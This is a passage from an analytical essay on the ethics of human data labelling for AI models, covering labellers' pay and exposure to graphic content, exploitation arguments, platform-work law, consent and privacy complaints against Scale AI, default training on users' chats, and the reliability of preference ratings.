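Scale told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task whenever they choose, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. The option to stop only helps workers who can afford to use it. If a platform pays nothing for unfinished tasks, a labeller who stops after twenty minutes loses the pay for that time, and may also worry about receiving fewer tasks later. Paying for the time already worked would remove the loss, and offering another equally well-paid task would reduce the worry.

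Outlier's workers could pause the on-screen timer to take a break, but they weren't paid while it was paused, even when they went to the toilet. A company that wants people to rest after reading something disturbing should pay them for that time.

In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tried to make images less upsetting by showing them to reviewers in black and white or blurred during their normal work. Reviewers felt better when the images were in black and white, but full blurring made the work difficult. Neither method helps people who review text.

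All four of Perrigo's interviewees said that Sama's counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful, though Sama said that it offered both individual and group sessions. In 2002 Rose, Bisson and colleagues reviewed trials of single debriefing sessions after a traumatic event. The sessions didn't prevent PTSD, and in one trial people who had them were more likely to have it a year later. Those trials mostly involved accidents and other single events rather than repeated exposure at work, and they aren't evidence against proper treatment for people who are already ill. But they suggest that a company can't make graphic work safe by adding a compulsory debriefing session at the end of the day.

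Limiting exposure is the most promising measure, because distress rises with the amount of disturbing material people see. But nobody has established how many hours are safe. A large data company could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to different daily limits, all on full pay, and comparing their symptoms over several months.

### Whether a job can wrong someone who is better off with it

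Critics of the industry often call it exploitative. They argue that labellers accept poor terms because their alternatives are worse, and that companies use this weakness to pay them less or expose them to more danger than is fair. Their most controversial claim is that this is wrong even if the labellers agree and benefit.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer gave the standard account of how a deal that both sides want can still be exploitative. In *Exploitation* (1996), he held that one person exploits another by taking unfair advantage of them. Suppose a labeller could otherwise earn $1 an hour, and an hour of labelling is worth $12 to a company. Any wage between $1 and $12 makes both better off. At $2, the labeller gains $1 and the company gains $10.

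Wertheimer judged fairness by the price, not by this unequal split. A patient who pays for a life-saving operation gains much more than the surgeon does, and nobody thinks the patient is exploiting the surgeon. Wertheimer compared the price with what people would agree to in a competitive market, where neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or lack of options. On this account, a wage of $2 would not be exploitative if many employers in Nairobi were competing for informed workers and the going rate was $1.50.

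Wertheimer also discussed what he called the non-worseness claim. A company does nothing wrong if it never hires anyone in Kenya. If it hires people there who agree to the terms and end up better off, it seems odd to say that it has behaved worse than a company that ignored them. Matt Zwolinski used similar reasoning to defend sweatshops in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007). Zwolinski argued that if poor workers choose a job because it is their best option, outsiders who ban it leave them worse off.

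In *Sweatshops and Respect for Persons* (2003), Denis Arnold and Norman Bowie reply that respect for workers requires companies to obey local labour law, provide safe conditions and pay a living wage, and to make sure their suppliers do the same. Jeremy Snyder's *Needs Exploitation* (2008) answers the non-worseness claim more directly by arguing that someone may be free not to enter a relationship and still have duties once they are in it. For example, a driver doesn't have to offer a stranger a lift, but has to drive safely if they do.

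Michael Kates argues in *The Ethics of Sweatshops and the Limits of Choice* (2015) that each worker may accept low pay because someone else will take the job otherwise, even though all of them would prefer a rule that raised everyone's pay. Their choices under the present rules therefore don't show that they would oppose such a change.

| Arrangement | Wertheimer's market test | The view that employers owe more |
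|---|---|---|
| A company honestly offers $2 an hour where similar jobs pay $1.50 | Probably fair | Wrong if a full-time worker can't live on it |
| A platform advertises $15 an hour but leaves a quarter of the time unpaid | Unfair if workers didn't know when they agreed | Wrong, and possibly illegal |
| A company assigns graphic text without effective protection | Unfair if informed workers with other options would demand more pay or protection | Wrong even with extra pay |
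| A client cancels a lawyer's $400-an-hour project after two days | Fair if the lawyer knew the risk | A minor complaint if the lawyer has other income |

Hidden unpaid time is wrong under both approaches, so one can object to it without settling the philosophical dispute. Low pay is harder to judge when workers are told the terms honestly. Defenders of sweatshops warn that higher wages could drive employers away, and an AI developer could move the work to another country or use AI judges instead. But wages can be a small part of what the developer pays. If Sama had raised its highest hourly pay from $2 to $4 and passed on the whole cost, OpenAI would have paid $14.50 an hour instead of $12.50, or 16 per cent more. OpenAI might have bought somewhat less labelling, but it probably would not have ended the project.

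The non-worseness claim is weakest for graphic material. It applies only if the labeller is better off, and someone who earns $2 an hour and develops PTSD probably isn't. People also can't properly agree to a risk that nobody has explained to them. Sama ended its work for OpenAI early, after a separate pilot project in which it collected images that included sexual abuse and extreme violence. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reports that Sama gave the content as its reason, while its employees heard that the reason was bad publicity. Ending a contract protects labellers from further exposure but takes away their income, so a fair contract would also specify what they receive if the work turns out to be too harmful to continue.

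### Employment status in the United States

Platforms usually classify labellers as independent contractors, who lack many of the legal protections that employees have, such as a minimum wage and paid overtime. Plaintiffs in several American lawsuits argue that this classification is wrong.

In December 2024 Steve McKinney sued Scale in San Francisco. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) describes the claim that Outlier recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used software to reduce or deny their pay. Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the case, according to the law firm King & Siegel's blog post *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the labellers were employees, and other companies can keep using contractors until one does.

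Mercor faces a similar claim in a lawsuit filed in federal court in Texas in May 2026, which accuses the company of misclassifying more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Workers have had less help from the federal government. Gazetteer SF reports that the Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale in May 2025, on the same day that another former worker sued the company.

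### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, makes it easier for platform workers to prove that they are employees. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive covers online work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere, so it can apply to an Outlier freelancer in Milan but not to one in Nairobi.

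People who work through an intermediary must have the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly. A human must decide whether to suspend an account, and the platform must give written reasons if it refuses to pay for work. Platforms also may not use automated systems in ways that put workers' physical or mental health at risk, as EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for health and safety at work, explains. But these duties fall on the platform, not on the AI developer that buys the data.

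EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, named three of them: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

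An EU directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until national law includes it, although courts should interpret existing law in line with it where they can. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that miss the deadline, but a fine doesn't recover a labeller's missing pay. For contracts that began before 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only to work done from that date.

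### The new international treaty

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (De Stefano, 2026, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*). Bot Populi reports that the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it and that fourteen other governments abstained, including those of the United Kingdom, India and Japan.

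The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers self-employed people as well as employees, and online work as well as deliveries. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) says that this includes data labelling and content moderation. States must ensure that platforms pay what they owe in full and on time. They must also guarantee employees at least the minimum wage, where one exists, but only have to consider extending it to the self-employed. A self-employed labeller whose contract sets a very low rate could therefore be paid in full, as the treaty requires, and still earn less than the minimum wage.

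Workers may also leave a situation they reasonably believe puts their life or health in "imminent and serious danger", without undue consequences. De Stefano, who advised the workers' side during the negotiations, thinks this covers an online worker faced with harmful content. That is a reasonable reading, but psychological harm often builds over months, and a labeller might struggle to show that any one passage posed an imminent danger. The separate duty to prevent work-related illness fits gradual harm better.

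The treaty might not cover everyone who labels data. It defines a platform partly by its use of automated decision-making, so the definition could exclude an outsourcing company whose managers assign work to staff in an office. Sama's Kenyan workers might then have to rely on ordinary employment law.

The treaty binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it can't come into force before June 2027. Its effect on labellers will depend largely on whether countries such as Kenya, where many of them live, ratify it.

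### Labellers' own organisations

Labellers have begun to organise without waiting for these laws. The Data Labelers Association, based in Nairobi, had about 800 members in October 2025 and was preparing a code of conduct for the large platforms. Kanyugi is its vice-president and Asia is its secretary general. Koebler reports that the association wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Content moderators in Kenya have also voted to form a union, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

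People who label data at home find it harder to organise than people who work in the same building. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told AlgorithmWatch that even delivery workers meet on the street, while data workers often know one another only through Facebook groups, if at all. The European directive could help because it requires platforms to give workers a private channel to contact one another and organise.

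## What labellers and users agree to

Before their first task, labellers usually accept a confidentiality agreement, a privacy policy and terms that let the company train models on what they write or choose. If their contracts forbid them to discuss their work, a private channel for organising is of little use to them. Chatbot users also accept terms when they open an account. Companies cite this acceptance when someone objects, but it justifies little if people didn't know what they were accepting or couldn't afford to refuse.

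### Four conditions for informed consent

The usual standard comes from research on people. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, divides informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It also requires researchers to tell people that they may withdraw at any time. For a labeller, this gives four conditions:

- disclosure: the company explains what the work is for, what it involves, what data it collects and what could go wrong
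- understanding: the labeller can follow the explanation, which may be in a second language
- free choice: nobody threatens or unduly pressures the labeller into agreeing
- withdrawal: the labeller can stop, and can take back what they have supplied where that is possible

Agreements vary a good deal. For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers hired people through Upwork. The offer described the task and the data to be collected, and stated that anyone who took the job also "implicitly accepted" an attached agreement. Taking the job is weak evidence that someone read the attachment.

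According to the consent page for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey about collecting data from people, participants could withdraw at any time, without giving a reason, by closing the browser window. Those participants were unpaid, whereas a labeller who closes the window may lose the pay for the task.

Developers often leave it to their suppliers to obtain consent. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of preference data, obtained consent for model training through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. It describes Translated's contracts as clearly written and free of any clause that waives the right to legal recourse. By contrast, SOMO, a Dutch research group, cites an Intercept Brasil report that a platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action.

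### Hidden clients and purposes

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* notes that Scale's platform Outlier doesn't reveal its clients. A developer has a fair reason to stay anonymous, since a competitor could learn a lot from knowing which skills it is paying people to teach a model. But some labellers would refuse to work for certain clients if they could identify them. Scale also works for the US military, which in May 2026 raised the ceiling of one agreement with the company from $100 million to $500 million. A pacifist working through Outlier would find it hard to check whether their tasks were for the military, though the agreement doesn't show that Outlier's freelancers do military work.

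The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information only if this is truly necessary for the research, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to inform participants afterwards where appropriate. A data company could meet a similar standard without naming its client by telling labellers whether a project is for a general chatbot, a weapons company or a police force, and letting them exclude kinds of work they object to.

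Confidentiality agreements do more harm when they stop people from seeking help. CommBox's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* summarises a 2026 report on AI workers in Asia and Africa, which found that these agreements routinely prevent workers from reporting harm. An agreement can protect a client's secrets and still let labellers speak to a doctor, a lawyer, a union or a regulator.

### Warnings about disturbing material

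*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) advises researchers to warn people before showing them offensive content. Scale says it does this, but *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit* reports that six people who had worked on Outlier sued the company in January 2025, alleging severe psychological harm from "deeply unsettling" material. Both claims could be true, because a warning may be too vague or come too late. A labeller who reads "This project contains sensitive content" may not expect to spend two hours asking a chatbot for ways to commit suicide.

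Even after a specific warning, people can't reliably predict how they will react to a month of such material. A company should therefore treat the first agreement as permission to start, and ask again as the work goes on.

### Training a replacement

Most of the Outlier workers interviewed for The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* believed they were training their replacements. One artist described "internalised shame and guilt" about helping to automate their ambitions.

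Companies should tell labellers when they plan to sell a model that does the labellers' usual job, but individual consent offers little protection. If an illustrator refuses the work, she loses the income and the company hires another illustrator, so the model improves anyway. Illustrators who never label anything may also lose commissions, and nobody asks for their consent. If automating an occupation is unfair to the people in it, they need collective bargaining or public policy rather than a better consent form.

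### Whether a labeller can withdraw a judgement

A company can easily let a labeller stop working, but it is harder to withdraw the judgements the labeller has already made. Before training, the company can delete a comparison from its database if it still knows who made it. Once the company has trained a reward model on the comparison, the judgement has affected parameters that thousands of other judgements also shaped, and the language model has learned from the reward model's scores. To remove the judgement's influence exactly, the company would have to retrain both models without it.

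One judgement usually has a tiny effect. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 labellers chose answer A, which gave a reward gap of ln(70/30), or 0.85. If one of the 30 who chose B withdraws, the gap becomes ln(70/29), or 0.88. Retraining a large model for that change would be hard to justify. If all 30 withdraw, the data contains no sign that anyone disagreed, and the best-fitting gap grows without limit. When members of a minority withdraw, the model can therefore become less responsive to that minority.

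Labellers have a stronger claim over text they wrote than over their ratings, especially if the text contains details of their lives. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* warns that models can reproduce personal data from their training text, and that the way models work makes it hard for AI companies to honour people's data rights. These risks are much lower for a click on "A is better".

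Anonymity can also prevent labellers from withdrawing their data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* presents the Community Alignment dataset, which contains comparisons from 3,603 people and was intended to be impossible to trace to any individual. If this worked, nobody can find one person's comparisons to delete them. A project could give each labeller a private code and a deadline for withdrawing, delete records on request until then, and remove the codes before training or publication.

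### When labellers are research subjects

The Common Rule, a set of US federal regulations, governs research on people. It defines a human subject as a living individual *about whom* a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with the person and using the resulting information, or by using private information that identifies them. An ethics board must generally review such research or certify that it is exempt.

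Labellers are difficult to classify as human subjects or not, because researchers get information *from* them that may not be *about* them. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) separate the clear cases from the doubtful ones in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*. The first three rows of the table use studies they discuss, and the last two extend their reasoning to preference comparisons.

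| What researchers do | What they analyse | Are the workers human subjects? |
|---|---|---|
| Assign workers at random to two ways of writing questions, then compare the results | The workers' performance | Yes |
| Ask people for seven truths and seven lies, then relate lying to age and gender | The workers | Yes |
| Pay people to mark parts of speech, then train a model | Language | Probably not, since the researchers could have done the task themselves |
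| Ask labellers which answer follows a written policy | The answers | Probably not |
| Ask labellers which answer they personally prefer, then compare countries | The labellers' opinions | Yes |

Coyne's distinction between labellers' roles matters here too, because a labeller who applies a developer's policy supplies information about the answers, while one who reports a personal preference supplies information about themselves. The Community Alignment project told people to follow their own opinions rather than an outside standard. It is less clear whether the rule covers a developer that trains on such opinions without analysing the people who hold them, but it could, because the rule also covers information that researchers merely "use".

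Kaushik and colleagues point out a loophole in ethical review. Suppose a team collects labellers' choices along with their ages and countries, publishes an anonymised version, and analyses only the models it trains. A second team then uses the published data to study how older and younger people differ. Under some institutions' policies, neither study needs ethical review, but a single study that did both would, even though the labellers' experience would be the same.

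Between 2015 and 2020, three leading language-processing conferences published 703 papers that used crowdworkers, and only 14 of them mentioned approval or exemption by an ethics board. Much of this research would probably qualify for exemption, but researchers bound by the rule can't decide that for themselves.

If labellers aren't human subjects, no ethics board has to check what they are told or whether they can withdraw. Even if they were, the Common Rule often wouldn't apply to a private developer, because it binds only institutions that take federal money or agree to follow it. Kaushik and colleagues treat labellers who aren't human subjects as extensions of the research team. But a university's research assistants usually have employment rights, which platform labellers often lack, so these labellers can end up with neither a subject's protections nor an employee's. The *Playbook*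 recommends following ethics-board practice even where no board has authority, but companies don't have to.

### The complaints against Scale AI

In Europe, data protection law applies whether or not a labeller counts as a research subject. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), but each complaint concerns only one of them, and it is not known how many experienced the alleged monitoring.

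Workers filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, two with Austria's regulator and one each with the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that a company with a main office in the EU normally deals with a single lead regulator. Scale has no such office, so each worker complained in the country where they live and work. The allegations in each complaint concern tracking, identity checks or requests for data.

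According to the complaints, as many as 19 trackers followed people while they worked. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a Dutch worker's record of network traffic on 22 May 2026 showed connections to services including LinkedIn, Google and Fullstory, which records how people use websites. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing. Bot Mutiny reports that DiPLab, a Paris research group that worked with noyb, found that someone could turn the records into a video of a whole work session.

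The complaints also describe identity checks by a company called Persona. Workers had to submit identity documents and a video of their face, and repeat this without being told why. noyb argues that the checks break EU rules on biometric data (body measurements that can identify someone).

From December 2025 to May 2026, four workers asked Outlier for copies of the data it held on them, and noyb says the company answered none of the requests. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to reply, or three for a complex request. Even if a request was complex and made on the last day of May, the reply would have been due by the end of August. A worker who is refused pay or locked out of an account may need these records to challenge the decision. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, use the same law to investigate how companies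 treat moderators.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" on 28 October. It told reporters that it discloses its practices, that contributors must consent to them, and that it uses its tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately. It also said it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

noyb has asked the four authorities to investigate its complaints and consider fines. None had ruled when Rijo wrote on 28 October, and none appears to have announced a decision since.

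### Testing Scale's reply

Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) says that the company may collect selfies, identity documents and facial measurements, both at sign-up and at regular intervals. It also says that the company shares personal information with social media and advertising networks. For data collected automatically, it lists items such as IP addresses and device types and refers readers to a separate cookies policy. A worker could read that description without expecting anyone to record their typing.

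Scale's own documents make it harder to claim that contributors consent. In its privacy policy, Scale justifies identity checks by its "legitimate interest" in preventing fraud. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, in a separate notice about screen monitoring, Scale says it doesn't rely on GDPR consent for the monitoring. On monitored projects, the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute, which can include private notifications. Scale says that workers start the tool themselves and that it doesn't record the webcam or microphone.

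A company may rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis for using workers' data. EDPB (2024), an opinion from the board of European data protection regulators, confirms that no legal basis ranks above another. But even if workers have accepted the terms, the company must still have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that workers' rights don't outweigh it.

Scale has good reason to check workers' identities. AlgorithmWatch found a black market in accounts for AI training platforms, and a client that pays for a doctor's judgement needs to know that a doctor gave it. These concerns support a check at sign-up and perhaps some later ones, but it is much harder to see why preventing fraud would require sending information about a worker's activity to an advertising network.

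The GDPR has a stricter rule for facial data. It prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but legitimate interest isn't. If regulators decide that Persona's checks fall under this rule, Scale will need another justification, and explicit consent would be the obvious one.

That consent would have to be free, and under the GDPR it isn't if people can't refuse without suffering for it. Scale's policy says workers may have an alternative to the face check "under certain circumstances", so workers outside those circumstances may have to choose between the check and their income from Outlier. Screen monitoring leaves more choice, because workers who refuse it can't do paid work on the projects that require it but can still take others. How much that helps depends on whether other projects are available. Thomas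 Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for DiPLab, told Reuters: "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available."

Labellers who move to another platform may still be monitored. Eurofound, an EU research agency, found that 53 per cent of the online platform workers it surveyed were subject to screenshots or keystroke logging. The figure was 57 per cent among those aged 18 to 34.

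A job condition such as a passport check isn't coercive just because the applicant needs the wage. A worker's acceptance carries weight when the condition serves the job and is no more intrusive than it has to be. Some identity checks would meet this standard, but the advertising trackers would not if noyb's account of them is accurate. In that case, a worker's acceptance of the terms wouldn't make the tracking fair.

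### Users as unpaid labellers

Developers also get preference data from users who were never hired as labellers. Lodoen and Orchard show ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two answers, and presume that OpenAI will train a reward model on the choice. That user is doing the same task as a paid labeller, but may click whichever answer lets them get on with their work. Someone who closes a tab or repeats a question may not know that they are giving feedback.

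Users' conversations reveal much more about them than their clicks do. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published leaked documents about an OpenAI programme called Project Lily. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarised what the user wanted, then rated and criticised several possible answers. Among other things, they were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human.

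The contractors didn't see usernames, but they sometimes saw a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, which could include where the person lived. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private, which suggests they didn't expect anyone to read it. Someone who worked with the conversations told Cox they didn't think users knew people were reading them.

OpenAI replied that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before contractors see a conversation. It acknowledged that sensitive details can get through, and has written that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references. Contractors had instructions to report any personal information they found. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

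A lawsuit over the programme followed. OpenAI's users had accepted its terms, so the ethical question resembles the one about Outlier. A sentence about "improving our models" discloses a purpose, but many people would take it to mean that software processes their words. If a company knows most users would be surprised that a contractor may read their chats, it should disclose that access where they type.

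### Default settings

Developers usually let users opt out of training, but few people change a default. In 2025 King and colleagues at Stanford studied the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. The companies' own policies and help pages described these settings for personal accounts in late 2025:

| Assistant | Default | How to refuse | What refusing didn't cover |
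|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on chats | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | If the user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Claude | Anthropic asked users to choose, with the switch already on for existing users | Turn the switch off | Models that Anthropic had already trained, and chats sent as feedback |
| Gemini | Google may use adults' chats, and people review some of them | Turn off the activity setting | Chats that people had already reviewed, which Google keeps for up to three years |
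| Meta AI | Meta may train on chats | In the EU, submit an objection | Most users outside Europe had no equivalent right |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally didn't train on data from paying business customers by default. People using the free versions had to find a setting to keep their conversations out of training, even when they were discussing something as private as a divorce.

Someone who has opted out and presses thumbs-down probably thinks they are reporting one bad answer, but under the rule about ratings they may be handing over everything they wrote before it. A developer could show the user exactly what it will receive and offer to send only the last exchange.

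Under the GDPR, leaving a switch in its preset position doesn't count as consent, so companies that train on users' chats by default in Europe tend to rely on legitimate interest. EDPB (2026), the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on web scraping, states that all three conditions for using this legal basis must hold. The second, that the processing is necessary, is especially demanding for chats, because a developer has to explain why it couldn't get the same benefit from volunteers.

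### Benefits, privacy and people who never agreed

Developers learn from real conversations what people ask for, as OpenAI did with its early customers. Paid labellers who invent prompts may not think of the confused, half-finished requests that people send when frightened or tired. Better answers to such requests help millions of people, including those who opt out.

This is a good argument for using some real conversations, but a weaker one for taking them by default. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If one in a thousand agreed to let people read selected chats, OpenAI would have more than 900,000 volunteers, while PRISM had 1,500 participants. Volunteers would differ from other users, and people with the most private problems would be least likely to agree, so the model might improve least for them. A developer could reduce that gap by paying people with relevant experience to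 write realistic conversations, or by asking for permission after a sensitive chat has ended.

Automatic training and human review also carry different risks. A model might reproduce a rare detail from its training data, while a contractor can understand a whole story and may recognise the person in it. Developers could offer a separate setting for each, because someone might be happy for software to learn from their chats but not want a stranger to read them.

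None of these settings helps the people users write about. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to support his sister, the only dentist in a small town, after her miscarriage. He can agree to share his own words but can't consent for her. She doesn't know the conversation exists, so she can't object or ask for its deletion. Even if her name were removed, a reviewer who knows the town could identify her.

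Asking everyone mentioned in a chat for permission would be impossible, and requiring it would make ordinary requests for advice unworkable. Developers can still be careful with chats that mention other people. They could exclude conversations that combine a third party with health, sex, crime or immigration status, or have labellers work from a rewritten version with a different job, town and family. If a user asked how to comfort a dentist after her miscarriage, for example, the rewritten version would keep most of what the model needs to learn about comforting someone while leaving out the dentist's real job, town and family.

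## Whether ratings record real preferences

A developer may learn little from ratings about what labellers think, even if it pays them fairly, obtains their informed consent and counts every judgement equally. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers have no view on two answers and split evenly between them, while the other 40 all prefer A. The count is 70 to 30 for A, and a reward model trained on these ratings will predict that 30% of people prefer B, although none of the labellers do.

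Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They divide ratings into four kinds. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend that the friend's husband is having an affair. The chatbot sets out both sides and recommends nothing. A labeller scores this answer from 1 to 100, and again two weeks later.

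| Kind of response | What the labeller does | What the researchers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no opinion of the answer, and enters 80 and then 30 just to move on | Leave the rating out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Gives 80 when the answer's balance stands out, and 50 when its lack of advice does | Ask in a better way and interpret the score with caution |
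| Measurement artefact | Means to give 80 both times, but once confuses the two ends of the scale and enters 20 | Fix the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine preference | Thinks a chatbot shouldn't make such decisions for people, and gives about 80 both times | Train on it |

A genuine preference can be unsettled. Someone who cares about a question but hasn't made up their mind might give a rating of 80 and then 60. A developer often can't tell from the scores alone whether a rater has an unsettled preference or no real preference.

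Labellers can rate consistently without understanding the question in the same way. If one always reads "helpful" as "comforting" and another always reads it as "informative", both will be consistent, but they will be judging different qualities.

### Evidence from opinion surveys

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who studied Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's answers in one interview poorly predicted their answers in the next. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real opinion but answered anyway.

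*The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 paper by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reviewed evidence that people often form their preferences while answering questions about them. Equivalent ways of asking can therefore produce different answers. For example, people may choose differently when told that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation than when told that 10 per cent die.

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen disputed Converse's explanation and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions. Likewise, a developer that blames labellers for inconsistent ratings may drop them when it should rewrite the question.

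### The same answer, scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, an international dataset in which people scored answers from up to four models. They found pairs of ratings that the same person gave on nearly identical prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

The paper reports 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) as inconsistent in one place and 24,138 of 43,933 (55 per cent) in another. The higher figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers matched prompts and not answers, and someone who gives a good answer 90 and a bad one 40 isn't being inconsistent. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations could produce about 48,000 pairs of different answers to the same prompt.

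The stronger evidence comes from 44 cases in which the same person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores differing by 35 points on average. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question.

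The researchers picked these cases because the scores differed, so the cases show that such ratings occur but not how often. The researchers also had to infer what people were thinking. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't imagine anyone having a real preference in such exchanges. But a person who scored a greeting at 10 may have seen a warmer one beside it and preferred that.

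### Harm ratings that depend on wording

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 chatbot requests were, from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline requests. Among these, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words. In 17 per cent of cases, a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. A safety filter trained on such ratings might block a dangerous request in one wording and let it through in another.

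There were only three pairs, and a single researcher decided that the requests in each pair were equivalent. Two of the requests were for ways to find weaknesses in an app, but only one ruled out exploiting them, so a labeller could reasonably consider the other more harmful.

### Where the figure of 18.6 per cent comes from

According to the paper's summary, removing the most inconsistent labellers from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of requests and moves mean ratings by more than 13 points. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency indirectly. They grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme:

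inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance in a random selection of that person's ratings

They treated a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. They then split the labellers at the median.

This measure is questionable because requests on the same theme can range from harmless to dangerous. Suppose Ana scores five requests about privacy at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and Ben scores them at 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95. The variances are 800 and 26. If the expected variance in a random selection is 800 for both, the ratio of actual to expected variance is 1 for Ana and 0.03 for Ben. Ana looks far less consistent, although she may have read the requests more carefully and might give the same scores tomorrow.

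Labellers with low ratios rated requests 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than those with high ratios. Removing the high-ratio half would move the overall mean by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five labellers and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of low-ratio labellers reached a different verdict on 17 requests, and panels of high-ratio labellers did so on 11. The total is 28 of 150, or 18.7 per cent, so the published figure seems to combine both comparisons. Removing only the high-ratio labellers changed about 11 per cent of verdicts. Some would probably have changed even if the researchers had removed half the labellers at random, because so many requests were borderline.

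Even the smaller effect matters ethically, because a developer that filtered labellers this way would get a stricter model without anyone deciding to make it stricter. Checking the remaining labellers' backgrounds wouldn't reveal the change, because age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers tested hardly predicted who had a high ratio.

### Asking again after three days

A more direct test is to ask people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 per cent).

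| First judgement | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9 per cent) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6 per cent) |

With only ten participants, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and the difference between strong and weak preferences may be due to chance.

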